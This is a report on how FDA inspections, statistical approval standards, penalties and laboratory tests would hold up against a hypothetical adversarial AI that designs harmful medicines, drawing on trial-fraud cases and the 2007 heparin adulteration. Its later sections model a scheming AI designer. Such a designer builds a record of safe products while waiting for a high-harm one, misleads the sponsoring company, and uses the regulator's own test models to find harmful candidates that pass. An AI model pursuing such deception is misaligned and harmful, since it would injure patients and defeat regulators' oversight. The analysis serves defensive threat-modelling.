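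From fiscal years 2012 to 2020, the FDA placed only 3% of its clinical research inspections in the most serious category, which calls for regulatory action. This figure can't show how common fraud is, because the FDA does not choose sites at random and the category also includes honest lapses. It may also understate the problems. When inspectors recommended the most serious category, reviewers at headquarters chose a milder one nearly 60% of the time, and some inspectors told GAO they found this frustrating. The FDA replies that clinics sometimes produce missing documents later, and that a vaguely worded protocol can permit conduct that looks wrong.

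The FDA also points out that its reviewers can exclude a site's data whatever category the inspection falls into. In a preliminary analysis, the agency found that reviewers recommended steps such as excluding data or requesting more information for 21% of the brand-name applications that received inspections in fiscal years 2015 to 2019. So inspections seem to affect the evidence much more often than you would expect from the 3% figure.

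Inspectors have less power over bioequivalence studies of generics, the kind of study that Vitarine faked. At the time of GAO's review, the rules for most of these studies did not specifically require a laboratory to follow its protocol or keep its study records, so an inspector could see poor conduct and be unable to cite it as a violation. The rules did require the laboratory to keep samples of the product, which let someone check later what it had tested. The FDA announced in 2020 that it planned to strengthen the rules, but by the end of 2023 it had postponed the draft five times.

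### How many sites it reaches

The FDA inspected about 1% of clinical trial sites in fiscal years 2000 to 2005, according to *OIG Releases Report of FDA's Oversight of Clinical Trials* by HHS OIG, the US health department's inspector general. HHS OIG combined several sources to get that figure because the FDA had no list of all trials. There is no equivalent figure for recent years. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the FDA still had no full list of the people and organisations it could inspect, though one partial database contained more than 350,000 clinical investigators.

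The number of inspections fell from a peak of over 970 in 2017 to 537 in 2022, according to *GAO Report on Clinical Research Inspections* (Claud and Richardson, 2024). The FDA attributes the fall mostly to the pandemic and a shortage of inspectors (it had about 100), and told GAO that the number of applications had not changed. GAO recommended that the agency find out which of its efforts to recruit and keep inspectors were working, and still listed the recommendation as open after the FDA replied in July 2025.

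During the pandemic, the FDA also began checking sites remotely by asking for documents and holding video meetings. It did this 321 times between fiscal year 2020 and March 2023. Of the 15 inspectors that GAO interviewed, nine preferred to visit in person and none preferred the remote method. Some pointed out that a site can edit or create documents after the FDA requests them. This makes the check much less useful if the site is dishonest.

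Suppose that a trial has 100 sites, that five of them falsified their data, and that the FDA inspects ten at random. The chance that it misses all five is (90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96), or about 58%, so the chance that it visits at least one is about 42%. Inspectors can visit a falsified site without finding the fraud, so the last column of the table assumes that each such visit exposes it half the time.

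| Sites inspected, out of 100 | Chance of visiting a falsified site | Chance of exposing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 7% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 10 | 42% | 23% |
| 20 | 68% | 41% |
| 45 | 95% | 72% |
| 100 | 100% | 97% |

With the usual three to five visits, the FDA would probably miss the fraud. Its ranking tool could improve the odds a lot. If the tool put all five falsified sites among the 20 most suspicious, and inspectors visited four of those 20 at random, they would have about a 72% chance of visiting at least one falsified site. But the tool helps only if false data look unusual or somebody has complained.

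Five sites out of 100 can't distort a trial's results much if they are of average size, so the low odds of catching them are not very alarming. If their invented patients never have side effects, a side effect that really occurs in 2% of patients will be reported in 1.9%. Larger frauds are more dangerous but easier to find. If 30 of the 100 sites had falsified their data, visits to four random sites would reach at least one of them about 77% of the time. A few inspections are therefore a reasonable defence against scattered cheating by clinics, as long as the sponsor is honest.

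### Trial sites abroad

Bollyky (2026) told Congress that since 2008 the FDA has accepted data from foreign studies it did not authorise in advance, provided that the studies meet ethical and scientific standards and that the FDA can inspect the site if it thinks this necessary. GAO found that about two thirds of the clinical investigators in a set of recent brand-name applications worked outside the United States, but the FDA carried out most of its investigator inspections inside the country. The FDA told GAO that it is more interested in results from American patients and that domestic visits use its resources more efficiently. These are reasonable grounds for inspecting more domestic sites, but they don't make data from foreign sites more trustworthy.

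China is the most contentious case. Between fiscal year 2012 and March 2023, the FDA made 730 clinical research inspections in India but only 46 in China, although by 2020 China was registering more trials each year than the United States. The agency can inspect there when it chooses to. *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, notes that the file for a drug approved in April 2025 includes three inspections of investigators in a trial run entirely in China.

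In September 2026 four senior FDA officials published a plan for closer oversight of foreign trial sites. The plan followed three deaths in gene therapy trials in China and a demand from two members of Congress that the FDA reject Chinese trial data unless it had recently audited the site. According to Applied Clinical Trials, a trade magazine, the agency is adding resources for foreign inspections, including inspections of more phase 1 trials, and updating its criteria for selecting sites. BioSpace reports that the FDA will also publish more of what inspectors find and ask sponsors earlier where their data come from. The officials warned sponsors not to rely on data from sites the FDA has been unable to inspect, and said that the agency can discard false data and withdraw an approval that no longer has enough support.

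The plan should help, though how much depends on the number of inspections. In the example above, increasing inspections from five to ten raises the chance of reaching a site with falsified data from 23% to 42%. The warning about access may matter more, because it gives sponsors a reason to avoid sites that won't open their records and requires few FDA resources.

### The patients who never took part

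A Florida case shows how a dishonest clinic can make false records look right. In November 2026 a jury convicted a doctor, Jaynier Moya, and three research coordinators over asthma drug trials at Pines Care Research Center in Pembroke Pines. A fifth employee had pleaded guilty in August. According to El Cronista's *The patients never existed! Florida medical team convicted in clinical trial scandal*, the scheme had begun by 2019 at the latest. The staff used identity documents from people who had never enrolled, paid other people to take the medical tests, and recorded the results under the supposed participants' names. The Justice Department's *Doctor and Staff Charged with Falsifying Data in Clinical Drug Trials*, which announced the indictment in June 2026, adds that the false results went into the databases used to evaluate the drugs.

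In this case, an inspector who compared the sponsor's data with the clinic's charts might have found that they agreed. The readings came from real people, much as Vitarine's measurements came from real capsules. To detect this kind of fraud, someone has to check that the named patients exist and that they themselves took the drug and the tests. The indictment came at least six years after the scheme began.

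Dishonest clinics also lie to inspectors. The owners of another research business in Florida, A&R Research Group, pleaded guilty in 2025 to a conspiracy in which they invented medical data for an asthma trial. The Justice Department says the business gave false data to both the sponsor and an FDA investigator. According to the department, in an earlier Miami case a jury convicted a clinic's chief executive of fraud and of making a false statement to an FDA investigator, and the judge sentenced him to 71 months in prison.

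In all of these cases the sponsor was a victim. It had paid for data on real patients and had every reason to want real data, so it could help catch the fraud. A sponsor also sees the results from all its sites and can notice when one site's look odd. Prosecutors say the case against Tellus, another Florida research company, began when a sponsor told the FDA about irregular patterns in the company's data. Such patterns are a reason to investigate but don't prove fraud. According to The Health Law Firm, the jury acquitted the chief executive and an employee of all charges, and convicted a doctor only of making false statements.

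### When the records are true

Every check described here looks for differences between what people recorded and what they did. If an adversarial designer's product really passes the tests, there may be no such differences, and inspecting all 100 sites would then find no falsified data. A clean inspection would show that the trial happened as the sponsor described it, but not whether the product causes harms that the trial did not measure.

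Whistleblowers would be less useful too. Thakur could expose Ranbaxy because the fraud involved people who knew it was wrong. If an AI system designed the harmful product and the company's staff believed in the product, they would have nothing to report. A human designer with accomplices would be at greater risk of exposure, since one of them might talk.

These checks are still necessary, because other tests of a product are of little use without them. In the earlier example of five tests, an adversarial designer needed about 100,000 candidates to expect one that passes. If the designer could falsify two of the results undetected, it would need only 1,000. If it could falsify all five, its first candidate would pass. Reliable records force the designer either to find a product that really passes, which may be difficult or even impossible, or to run the ordinary risks of fraud. If the product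 reaches patients and some fall ill, investigators who can trust the factory's records can rule out a bad batch much sooner and start to suspect the design.

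## Why penalties deter a profit-seeking sponsor but not an adversarial designer

Regulators catch only some of the companies that cheat, so they also try to make cheating unprofitable. Fines, such as the $500 million Ranbaxy paid, are one way to do this. The approval test is another, because a sponsor has to pay for a trial before it knows the result. Economists and statisticians have modeled how strict the test must be to deter a sponsor that knows its drug is useless, assuming that the sponsor wants to make money.

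### When a useless drug is worth testing

The sponsor in these models knows from private information, perhaps early experiments that went badly, that its drug doesn't work. It can still run a trial without falsifying anything and hope for a lucky result. The regulator is the principal and the sponsor is the agent, so this field is known as principal-agent hypothesis testing.

Let alpha be the false-approval rate, the chance that a useless product passes. Let C be the cost of the trial and R the profit from approval before subtracting C. A sponsor with a useless product pays C whatever happens and earns R with probability alpha. Its average gain is alpha × R − C, so the trial is profitable on average only if alpha × R is greater than C.

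Suppose the trial costs $50 million and alpha is 2.5% (half the conventional 5% level, because half of the fluke results count against the drug). The sponsor breaks even if approval is worth $2 billion. At $1 billion it loses $25 million on average, and at $5 billion it gains $75 million. Repeating the trial doesn't help when approval is worth $1 billion, since 40 trials would cost $2 billion and produce one expected approval.

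A regulator that knows C and R can deter the bluff by keeping alpha below C/R. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) derives this rule and estimates the ratio at around 15% for an average phase 3 trial. In Tetenov's account, the test is meant to discourage people who already know their idea is bad. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) argues that the supply of bad ideas is almost unlimited, so a regulator that made them profitable to test could be swamped.

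The 15% is a rough figure. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, gets it by dividing an average phase 3 cost of $119.2 million by $802 million. The $802 million is the average research and development cost of an approved drug, which he uses as a stand-in for its profit. For drugs in the top tenth by sales, which earn about 5.5 times the average, the ratio falls to 2.7%.

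### How the FDA's standards compare

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, are more worried about bluffing because they consider cheap trials and very profitable drugs, both of which a sponsor that wanted to bluff would look for. They assume that phase 3 costs $50 million and calculate a sponsor's average gain from testing a placebo under three simplified versions of the FDA's rules.

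| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Average gain if approval is worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | about zero | $450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

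Requiring two successful trials deters almost any bluff. The loosest rule is uncommon, but Bates and colleagues point out that the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without. The agency also has a lot of discretion, so no row describes its practice exactly.

Bluffing can do a lot of damage when it is profitable. In another of their examples, a trial costs $10 million, approval is worth $1 billion, and the test passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If useless drugs outnumber effective ones by 20 to one and every sponsor runs a trial, 56% of the approved drugs will be useless.

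Bates and colleagues propose limiting a sponsor's profit according to the strength of its evidence. For a trial that costs $50 million, the regulator could offer a choice between a cap of $2 billion for passing a test with an alpha of 2.5% and a cap of $10 billion for passing one with an alpha of 0.5%. A useless drug would earn at most $50 million on average under either option, which is no more than the trial costs, so its sponsor could not expect to profit from testing it. A sponsor with a very effective drug would probably choose the harder test. The FDA does not currently limit profits.

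*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the idea to drugs that reach some patients before the trials have finished. A sponsor that may stop whenever the results look good has more chances to get lucky, so the paper uses a running score of the evidence. A useless drug has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching a score of 20, and at most a one in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. The regulator could let the sponsor earn $1 billion when the score reaches 20, and the sponsor of a useless drug would still earn no more than $50 million on average.

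### What the drug-approval data show

A strict test can also discourage sponsors with useful drugs that would earn little. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) accounts for this effect and lets the sponsor choose the size of its trial. It calculates a critical threshold, the value of alpha at which a sponsor whose drug is exactly as good as existing treatments breaks even. At or below that threshold, no sponsor with a worse drug gains by taking part, so tightening the test further prevents no false approvals and keeps out some good drugs.

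Hossain and colleagues then collected public figures on costs and revenues for cancer drugs, cardiovascular drugs and vaccines. The conventional threshold of 0.05 was about right for a drug with the median revenue in each group. For example, the median cardiovascular drug has fixed costs of $141 million, which is 4% of its revenue of about $3.56 billion. Adding 300 trial participants at roughly $130,000 each raises costs to about 5% of revenue. For a cancer drug that earns around $5 billion, the critical threshold is between 0.1 and 0.2, and they suggest that looser standards might bring in more drugs of that kind.

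This is weak evidence that the deterrent works. The figures are rough, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge, and they describe costs and revenues, not whether any sponsor decided against a bluff. The result also depends on which costs count. The median fixed cost for a cancer drug, $648 million, includes research and development. A sponsor that takes up an abandoned compound has already spent that money, or never needs to. If it has only a $50 million trial left to pay for, the break-even alpha for a $5 billion drug is 1%.

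### What a penalty adds

None of these calculations includes an explicit fine. Bates and colleagues note that theirs leaves out factors such as lawsuits, damage to the sponsor's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for a drug with marginal evidence. If a sponsor faces a chance d of paying a penalty F after its useless drug wins approval, its average gain becomes alpha × (R − d × F) − C. The break-even value of R then rises from C/alpha to C/alpha + d × F.

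A 20% chance of paying a $500 million penalty raises the break-even value in the earlier example from $2 billion to only $2.1 billion. The effect is small because the sponsor risks the penalty only if its drug passes, which happens in one case in 40, and then it also has the profit. At the same odds, the penalty would have to be $15 billion to deter the $5 billion bluff.

Penalties would deter much more strongly if they also applied to failed bluffs. If every bluff carried an expected penalty of $100 million, the break-even value would be $6 billion. But a failed bluff looks just like an honest failure, and the sponsor may not have broken any rule. Punishing all failed trials would mostly hurt honest companies.

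Losing the market is probably a better deterrent than a fine. Hossain and colleagues argue that an ineffective drug would rarely earn blockbuster revenue, because doctors and surveillance after approval would generally expose it. If a useless drug earned $1 billion before sales collapsed, instead of $5 billion, the bluff would lose money even without a fine. Lawsuits and damage to reputation can also deter a company more than their average cost alone would. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) treats them as reasons for companies to avoid risk, and a cautious company may pass up a bluff that would pay on average.

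The regulator can also learn something from a sponsor's decision to run a trial. In the simplest version of their model, with C at $50 million, R at $1 billion and alpha at 2.5%, a sponsor that takes part must believe that its drug has at least a 2.6% chance of working. If the drug passes, the chance that it is useless is then at most 49%, even if the regulator knows nothing else about it. If R is $5 billion, the regulator can infer nothing from the decision, because even a sponsor that is sure its drug is useless would take part.

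### When harm is the aim

An adversarial designer wants its product to do harm rather than make a profit. Let H be the value it places on that harm, in the same units as the cost C, and let B be the chance that the product passes. The designer gains from a trial if B × H is greater than C. Its share of C may be close to zero if a company that believes in the product pays for the trial.

Changing alpha has little effect on this condition, because alpha is the pass rate of useless products and the designer's product need not be useless. Suppose the designer's vaccine prevents the disease but also causes a harm that the trial doesn't measure. With an alpha of 2.5%, it has a 90% chance of passing. If the regulator cuts alpha to 0.0625% without enlarging the trial, a useless product becomes 40 times less likely to pass, but the harmful vaccine still passes about half the time, as does an equally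 effective safe one. A larger trial would restore the chances of both vaccines, and the regulator can be certain of keeping the designer out only by approving nothing.

The models exclude an adversarial designer by assumption. In their basic versions, one number describes a product's quality, and a product that does well in trials is also good for patients. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025) also assume that sponsors "cannot alter test outcomes directly" and can choose only whether to take part. They think this assumption suits trials that the sponsor has registered in advance or that outsiders verify. But registration fixes the trial's plan, and an adversarial designer has already shaped the product by then.

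Fines don't deter a designer that has no use for money, and they come after the injuries. A cap on profits would not deter it either, though a cap that limited sales would also limit the number of people exposed. Staged approval, as Chugg and colleagues describe it, could also limit exposure for a while. But a product that worked would soon have the evidence for wider use, unless its harm had already shown up in the first patients.

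### Punishing the company in between

An AI system cannot currently apply for approval on its own. A human company has to manufacture the product, pay for the trials and sign the application. That company can lose money and its reputation, and its managers can go to prison. A regulator could therefore ignore the designer's aims and hold the company responsible for whatever it submits.

Penalties work only if the company can do something about the risk. A penalty can stop a company from submitting a product it knows to be harmful, but here the company believes the product is good. Tetenov extends his model to sponsors who are unsure of their product's value, and shows that a strict enough test still deters the bad bets. But he assumes that the sponsor's beliefs are rational, meaning that the regulator would adopt them if it knew them. If an AI system had misled the company, the company would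 be confident in its mistaken beliefs and would expect approval and a profit.

A company that can't recognise a harmful design may still pay for more checks. Suppose it thinks that one design in 1,000 is harmful, that a harmful one would cost it $10 billion in damages, and that an independent check would catch half of them. The check saves it $5 million per design on average, so it should be willing to pay up to that much. If the check catches only 1% of harmful designs, it is worth $100,000. If it catches half but the company thinks that only one design in a million is harmful, it is worth $5,000. So liability can create demand for checks, but only if there is a check that finds the fault and the company takes the danger seriously. Liability could also persuade companies to avoid AI systems whose designs they can't examine.

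The company must also expect to pay for harms it did not know about. American law weakens this incentive for vaccines. Congress set up a compensation fund in 1986 for people injured by childhood vaccines, and in 2011 the Supreme Court held that the same law bars injured people from suing a manufacturer over a defect in a vaccine's design. Congress had good reasons to limit these lawsuits, which had been driving manufacturers out of the market. Whatever the law says, a company can't pay more than it has. If $2 billion in liability would bankrupt it, the check in the example above is worth only $1 million to it, instead of $5 million.

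### A designer that fears discovery

The designer might also have something to lose. Tetenov models a single encounter in which reputation plays no part, but an AI system that designs one vaccine may expect to design others. If people discovered that it had deliberately designed a harmful one, they would presumably stop using the system. A designer with longer-term aims could decide that one harmful product isn't worth the risk.

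Let H be the value that the designer places on the harm from this product, V the value it places on its future opportunities, and d the chance that a harmful product leads to its discovery. If the product is almost certain to pass and costs the designer nothing, the risk of discovery deters the designer when d × V is greater than H. If V is ten times H, a chance of discovery above 10% is enough.

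The evidence on AI systems' aims doesn't establish that any of them would reason like this. Even if one did, discovery would require more than a recall, because investigators would have to connect the injuries to the product, rule out a manufacturing fault, and conclude that the designer had intended the harm. An intended harm may look exactly like an unforeseen side effect, so d could be low even if the regulator withdrew the product quickly. Detailed records of how the system arrived at each design, kept in a form it can't alter, would probably raise d.

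For penalties to deter the designer, it must also expect to have a future. A system that expects its developer to replace it next year has less to lose, unless it cares about what its successors can do. And if a single product could achieve most of its goals, the value of H may exceed anything it would give up.

Fear of discovery may only make the designer wait. A designer that values its future highly would avoid small harms that might expose it and wait for a product with a large enough H, such as a vaccine for hundreds of millions of people. Until then, it would have good reason to design good medicines. A regulator that had seen 20 safe products from the same system could reasonably conclude that the system was competent, but not that it was honest, because a patient adversary would have produced the same record.

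## Laboratory tests and the heparin adulterant that passed them

A regulator that can't deter an adversarial designer has to catch the designer's product, and laboratory testing is its first chance to do so. Laboratories run four main kinds of test on a medicine.

| Test | What the laboratory measures | What it compares the result with |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whether the sample is the named substance | A reference sample or its known pattern |
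| Purity | How much of anything else the sample contains | Limits in the specification |
| Potency | How strong the sample's intended effect is | A reference sample of known strength |
| Toxicity | Harm to cells or animals | Untreated cells or animals |

Identity, purity and potency tests, like the lot-release tests on vaccines, show whether a batch matches its specification, not whether the specification is safe. A pure thalidomide tablet of the right strength would have passed all three. Most routine quality testing is of this kind because, after approval, the manufacturer mainly needs to know that each new batch is the same as those patients took in the trials.

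Toxicity tests measure harm directly, but sponsors mostly run them during development and on small numbers of animals. If a harm affects one animal in 1,000 at the dose people will take, a study of 40 animals has about a 4% chance of producing at least one case. Toxicologists therefore give much larger doses. If a larger dose raises the rate to one in ten, the chance of at least one case is over 98%. Larger doses help only if the harm increases with the dose and occurs in the species tested.

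The nearest real example of a product chosen to pass its tests is a blood thinner that somebody adulterated in 2007.

### A cheaper substance that met the standard

Heparin prevents blood clots, and doctors give it to patients before dialysis and some kinds of surgery. Manufacturers extract it from pig intestines, which for the American market come mostly from China. The United States Pharmacopeia (USP), a non-governmental body whose standards American drugs must generally meet by law, has had a standard for heparin since 1950. The standard measured potency with a clotting test.

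*Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* describes the assumption behind this approach, which is that a contaminated sample would be weaker than pure heparin and so would fail. This is reasonable for accidents, since most things that get into a drug by mistake presumably dilute it, but it doesn't hold if someone picks a contaminant that also does well in the clotting test.

Someone adulterated heparin with oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), which resembles heparin and costs far less. According to Szajek, Chess and colleagues (2016), in *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis*, OSCS could meet the official tests of the time, including the clotting test. A careful laboratory could therefore measure the adulterated heparin correctly, report the results honestly and still pass it.

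Inspections that might have helped were missing or late. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Heparin* (2012), the FDA approved a Chinese plant to supply Baxter, one of the two largest American heparin manufacturers, without inspecting the plant, partly because the agency had confused it with another site in its database. Baxter began buying from the plant in 2004 and first audited it in 2007. But the adulterant probably entered the supply chain before the plant, so even a good inspection there could have missed it.

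### From sick patients to a molecule

The first reactions that investigators later identified occurred in November 2007. Patients, many of them on dialysis, suffered nausea, shortness of breath and falls in blood pressure, often within 30 minutes of a dose. According to GAO's *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010), reports reached the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on 7 January 2008. Investigators at first suspected a medical device, but on 9 January the CDC told the FDA that Baxter's heparin might be responsible. Baxter recalled nine lots on 17 January.

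Blossom, Kallen and colleagues (2008) describe the CDC's investigation in *Outbreak of Adverse Reactions Associated with Contaminated Heparin*. They compared 21 dialysis centres that had reported reactions with 23 that had not. All 21 used Baxter's heparin, but only one of the other 23 did. Unopened vials from the affected centres contained OSCS. The investigators knew the lot number for 54 reactions, 52 of which followed a dose of contaminated heparin.

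Chemists could compare suspect lots with clean ones, so they did not need to know what they were looking for. GAO's timeline shows that the FDA could tell contaminated heparin from clean heparin by late February but did not identify the contaminant until 17 March. The laboratories used orthogonal tests, which examine the same product using unrelated physical principles. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) records how a molecule's atoms respond in a strong magnetic field. Capillary electrophoresis separates molecules by how they move through a thin tube under a voltage, and a third method measures how far a sample rotates polarised light.

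HealthDay's *Heparin Contaminant Activates Contact System* reports that Kishimoto, Viswanathan and colleagues (2008) examined 13 lots linked to reactions. All 13 contained OSCS and set off a harmful response in human blood plasma. OSCS made in a laboratory also set off a harmful response. This is stronger evidence that OSCS caused the reactions than its presence in the vials alone, because a contaminant can be present without being the cause.

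Identifying the adulterant took about ten weeks from the first report, which is fast for an unknown molecule. Some of the outside scientists who helped the FDA had ties to heparin companies, and GAO criticised the agency for not addressing these conflicts of interest. This may be a common problem, because the people who know an unusual drug best often work with the companies that sell it.

### How many people it harmed

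Published death tolls differ widely. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* gives 81 deaths and 785 reports of serious reactions, while *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* gives more than 100 deaths in North America alone. Szajek and colleagues refer only to several deaths in the United States.

The reports behind these figures are hard to interpret. FDA's *Information on Adverse Event Reports and Heparin* counts 246 deaths after heparin from January 2007 to May 2008, of which 149 involved allergic symptoms or low blood pressure. In 2006 there were 55 deaths, only three of them with such symptoms. But many heparin patients are very ill and would have died anyway, and publicity probably encouraged doctors to report deaths they would otherwise have put down to other causes. Almost all of the 149 reports arrived in 2008, including most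 of those about deaths in the first ten months of 2007.

When the FDA reviewed 94 of the death reports individually, it judged heparin a probable or likely cause of three deaths. It didn't know whether those three patients had received contaminated heparin, because their reports gave no lot numbers. GAO found lot numbers in only 13 of the 94 reports. The evidence that the contaminated lots caused the outbreak is strong, but nobody can reliably count the deaths they caused.

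Most people who received contaminated heparin seem to have been unharmed. Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2014), in *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery*, consider it likely that millions of American patients received it. If one million did, and 785 had a serious reaction, the rate was about one in 1,300, but the true rate was probably higher because reactions were under-reported. Some contaminated heparin also reached a Brazilian hospital, whose patients had no such reactions.

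The outbreak may also have begun earlier than anyone noticed. *Finding Potential Adverse Events in the Unstructured Text* describes a search of hospital records that found an increase in low blood pressure after heparin, starting before 2006. The doctors and nurses who wrote the notes had not linked the low blood pressure to the drug. This finding is tentative because the researchers didn't know which patients had received contaminated lots, but the cases became less frequent when the recalls began.

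### Evidence that somebody chose it

Nobody has publicly identified the adulterator, so the evidence for a deliberate choice is circumstantial, but the financial motive is clear enough. Pew Charitable Trusts reports that OSCS cost nearly 100 times less to produce than heparin. Disease had reduced China's pig herds, and the cost of heparin more than doubled between May and November 2007. One industry insider estimated that the sellers used one to three tons of OSCS and profited by $1 million to $3 million.

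*Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* compares crude and finished heparin and concludes that somebody added the contaminants intentionally at an early stage of production. The FDA also believes the motive was money. But China's government refused the FDA's request to conduct a criminal investigation in China and denied that the contamination had happened there, according to PharmTech (2010).

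The choice of OSCS is probably the best evidence that the adulterator had the tests in mind, because an ordinary cheap filler would have lowered the potency reading. It is much less clear whether the adulterator knew that OSCS was dangerous. A seller who hoped to keep selling would have had good reason to prefer something harmless, since the injuries ended the scheme.

### The new standard

USP revised its heparin standard in three stages. In June 2008 it added NMR and capillary electrophoresis as identity tests and required laboratories to look specifically for OSCS. In 2009 it replaced the clotting test with one that measures how heparin works with a particular blood protein to block two clotting enzymes. Many substances can slow clotting, but far fewer do so in this way, and Szajek and colleagues report that the new test avoids interference from OSCS. The 2009 revision also replaced electrophoresis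 with a form of chromatography that separates molecules by how strongly they stick to a charged material. In 2014 USP tightened the limits on other impurities and set limits on the size of heparin's molecules.

NMR can detect as little as 0.25% OSCS by weight in a sample, and chromatography as little as 0.1%. At the insider's estimate of about $1 million profit per ton of OSCS, an adulterator who stayed below 0.1% could replace at most a kilogram in each metric ton of heparin and would earn about $1,000, which is too little to justify the effort. But an amount too small to be profitable may still be harmful, and an adversarial designer would care only about the harm.

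The new tests have caught adulterated heparin. By the end of June 2010 the FDA had collected 141 heparin samples, and three contained OSCS. One came from a December 2008 shipment of crude heparin, six months after the first revision, so somebody was still supplying contaminated material.

An adulterator could have evaded a test for OSCS alone by using a different substance. The NMR test also checks parts of the spectrum where pure heparin produces no signal, so it can reveal an unfamiliar substance. *Orthogonal analytical approaches to detect potential contaminants in heparin* found that combining NMR and electrophoresis effectively detected a range of possible contaminants. Szajek and colleagues don't think any other contaminant could get past the new standard, though some of them helped write that standard. They add that drugs that need a potency test carry a broader risk than drugs whose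 chemical structure a laboratory can confirm directly.

Orthogonal tests help because a substance that imitates heparin in one respect will usually differ from it in another. Running the clotting test ten times on the same adulterated sample would probably have produced ten passes. To pass the new standard, an adulterant would need the right magnetic signal, charge, range of sizes and action on the clotting enzymes, and a molecule that matched heparin in every measurable way would very likely be heparin.

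The old clotting test was also published and fixed, which gave an adulterator plenty of time to find a substance that met it. The new standard is published too, since manufacturers have to know what they must meet, and it will become outdated in turn unless USP keeps revising it. (This is one argument for regulators to keep some tests undisclosed.)

### Melamine in milk

A similar fraud came to light in China in September 2008. Milk buyers estimated protein by measuring nitrogen, which protein contains. Some suppliers watered down their milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen, so that the milk appeared to have enough protein. Some of the milk went into infant formula. By the official count, six babies died and nearly 300,000 fell ill, many with kidney stones.

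Like the heparin test, the milk test was accurate but not specific to what buyers were paying for. It measured nitrogen, which melamine also contains, instead of protein. A test that measured protein itself would have exposed the watered milk even if nobody had thought of melamine, so buyers didn't need to guess what a cheat might add.

### Why a new product is harder

The people who adulterated heparin and milk wanted money. They probably did not want to injure anyone, and the injuries helped investigators discover the adulteration. They also substituted another substance for a known product. Decades of use had shown that genuine heparin was safe enough, so its specification was basically sound, but the tests checked it badly. USP could fix that with better tests.

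If an adversarial designer creates a new vaccine, the sponsor writes the specification from the designer's own product. Orthogonal identity tests would then confirm that each batch was what the designer intended. They would still expose a factory that altered the product after the trials, but they couldn't show that the original design was safe. Having an independent manufacturer make the vaccine from the same instructions couldn't show that either.

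The CDC could compare contaminated heparin with uncontaminated heparin. If the fault were in the vaccine's design, every lot would have it, so investigators would have to compare people who received the vaccine with people who didn't. That is harder to do well because the two groups may differ in other ways.

The most useful laboratory tests for a new product are tests for harm, such as the one Kishimoto and colleagues ran when they exposed human plasma to the suspect heparin. But they already knew what the patients' reactions looked like, so they could choose a test to match. A toxicologist examining a new vaccine has to decide which harms to look for before anyone has been injured.

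### Replacing animals with models

The FDA is changing how sponsors look for harm. In April 2025 it published a *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, which proposes replacing many animal studies with computer models, tests on human cells and "organs-on-chips", small devices that hold living human cells and imitate an organ. The FDA aims to make animal testing "the exception, not the norm" within three to five years, according to the *Progress Report* (2026) of NAVS, an American group that campaigns against animal experiments.

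The agency has good reasons for the change. FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) describes a 2006 trial of an antibody called TGN1412. Monkeys had tolerated up to 500 times the planned human dose, but all six volunteers had a life-threatening immune reaction within minutes of receiving the drug. The FDA says tests on human blood and immune cells can now predict such reactions, although a 2015 paper it cites found that tests on whole blood predicted this one poorly. The FDA also notes that over 90% of drugs that appear safe in animals never win approval. This is weaker evidence, since many of those drugs fail because they don't work, which a safety study isn't meant to detect.

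So far the FDA has changed only some of its requirements. Under draft guidance from December 2025, a three-month primate study, together with other evidence, can replace a six-month study for many antibody drugs, and some need no primate study. In March 2026 the agency issued broader draft guidance on how sponsors can show that a new method is reliable. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA drafts guidance on animal testing alternatives* that this guidance urges companies to adopt such methods. Validated alternatives exist for skin sensitisation and for impurities that cause mutations, but not for long-term toxicity or harm to a developing fetus. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* that a group of experts saw an early impact but expected that it would be difficult to use the methods more widely and to get regulators in different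 countries to agree on them.

Computer models could make up a large part of the new system. The FDA reviewed 15 years of alternative methods that sponsors had submitted to its drug center and found that 49% were computer-based and 44% used cells or other laboratory material. An honest sponsor can use a computer model to discard dangerous candidates early and cheaply, but an adversarial designer could use the same model to find dangerous candidates that pass.

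Suppose an animal study misses 30% of harmful products and the computer model that replaces it misses only 5%. When the errors are honest, the model lets through one-sixth as many harmful products. Suppose also that an adversarial designer can predict the animal study's result correctly 90% of the time, but has its own copy of the model. A harmful product that the designer expects to pass the animal study will do so about 79% of the time, so the study still stops about one attempt in five. A harmful product that passes the designer's copy of the model will always pass the regulator's copy if the two are the same. The designer has to try about 20 candidates on average to find one, but each might cost it a dollar. By the FDA's figures, a typical antibody programme uses 144 primates at up to $50,000 each, or up to $7.2 million in total.

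These miss rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much easier a simulated test is to design against. The effect would be smaller if the regulator ran a model the designer had never seen. It would also be smaller for tests on living cells, because these tests take time and materials and the cells may behave in ways the designer didn't predict. But the FDA plans an open repository of toxicity data, and developers could train both the AI systems that design drugs and the models that check them on the same records. Both might then be wrong about the same products, even if nobody intended harm.

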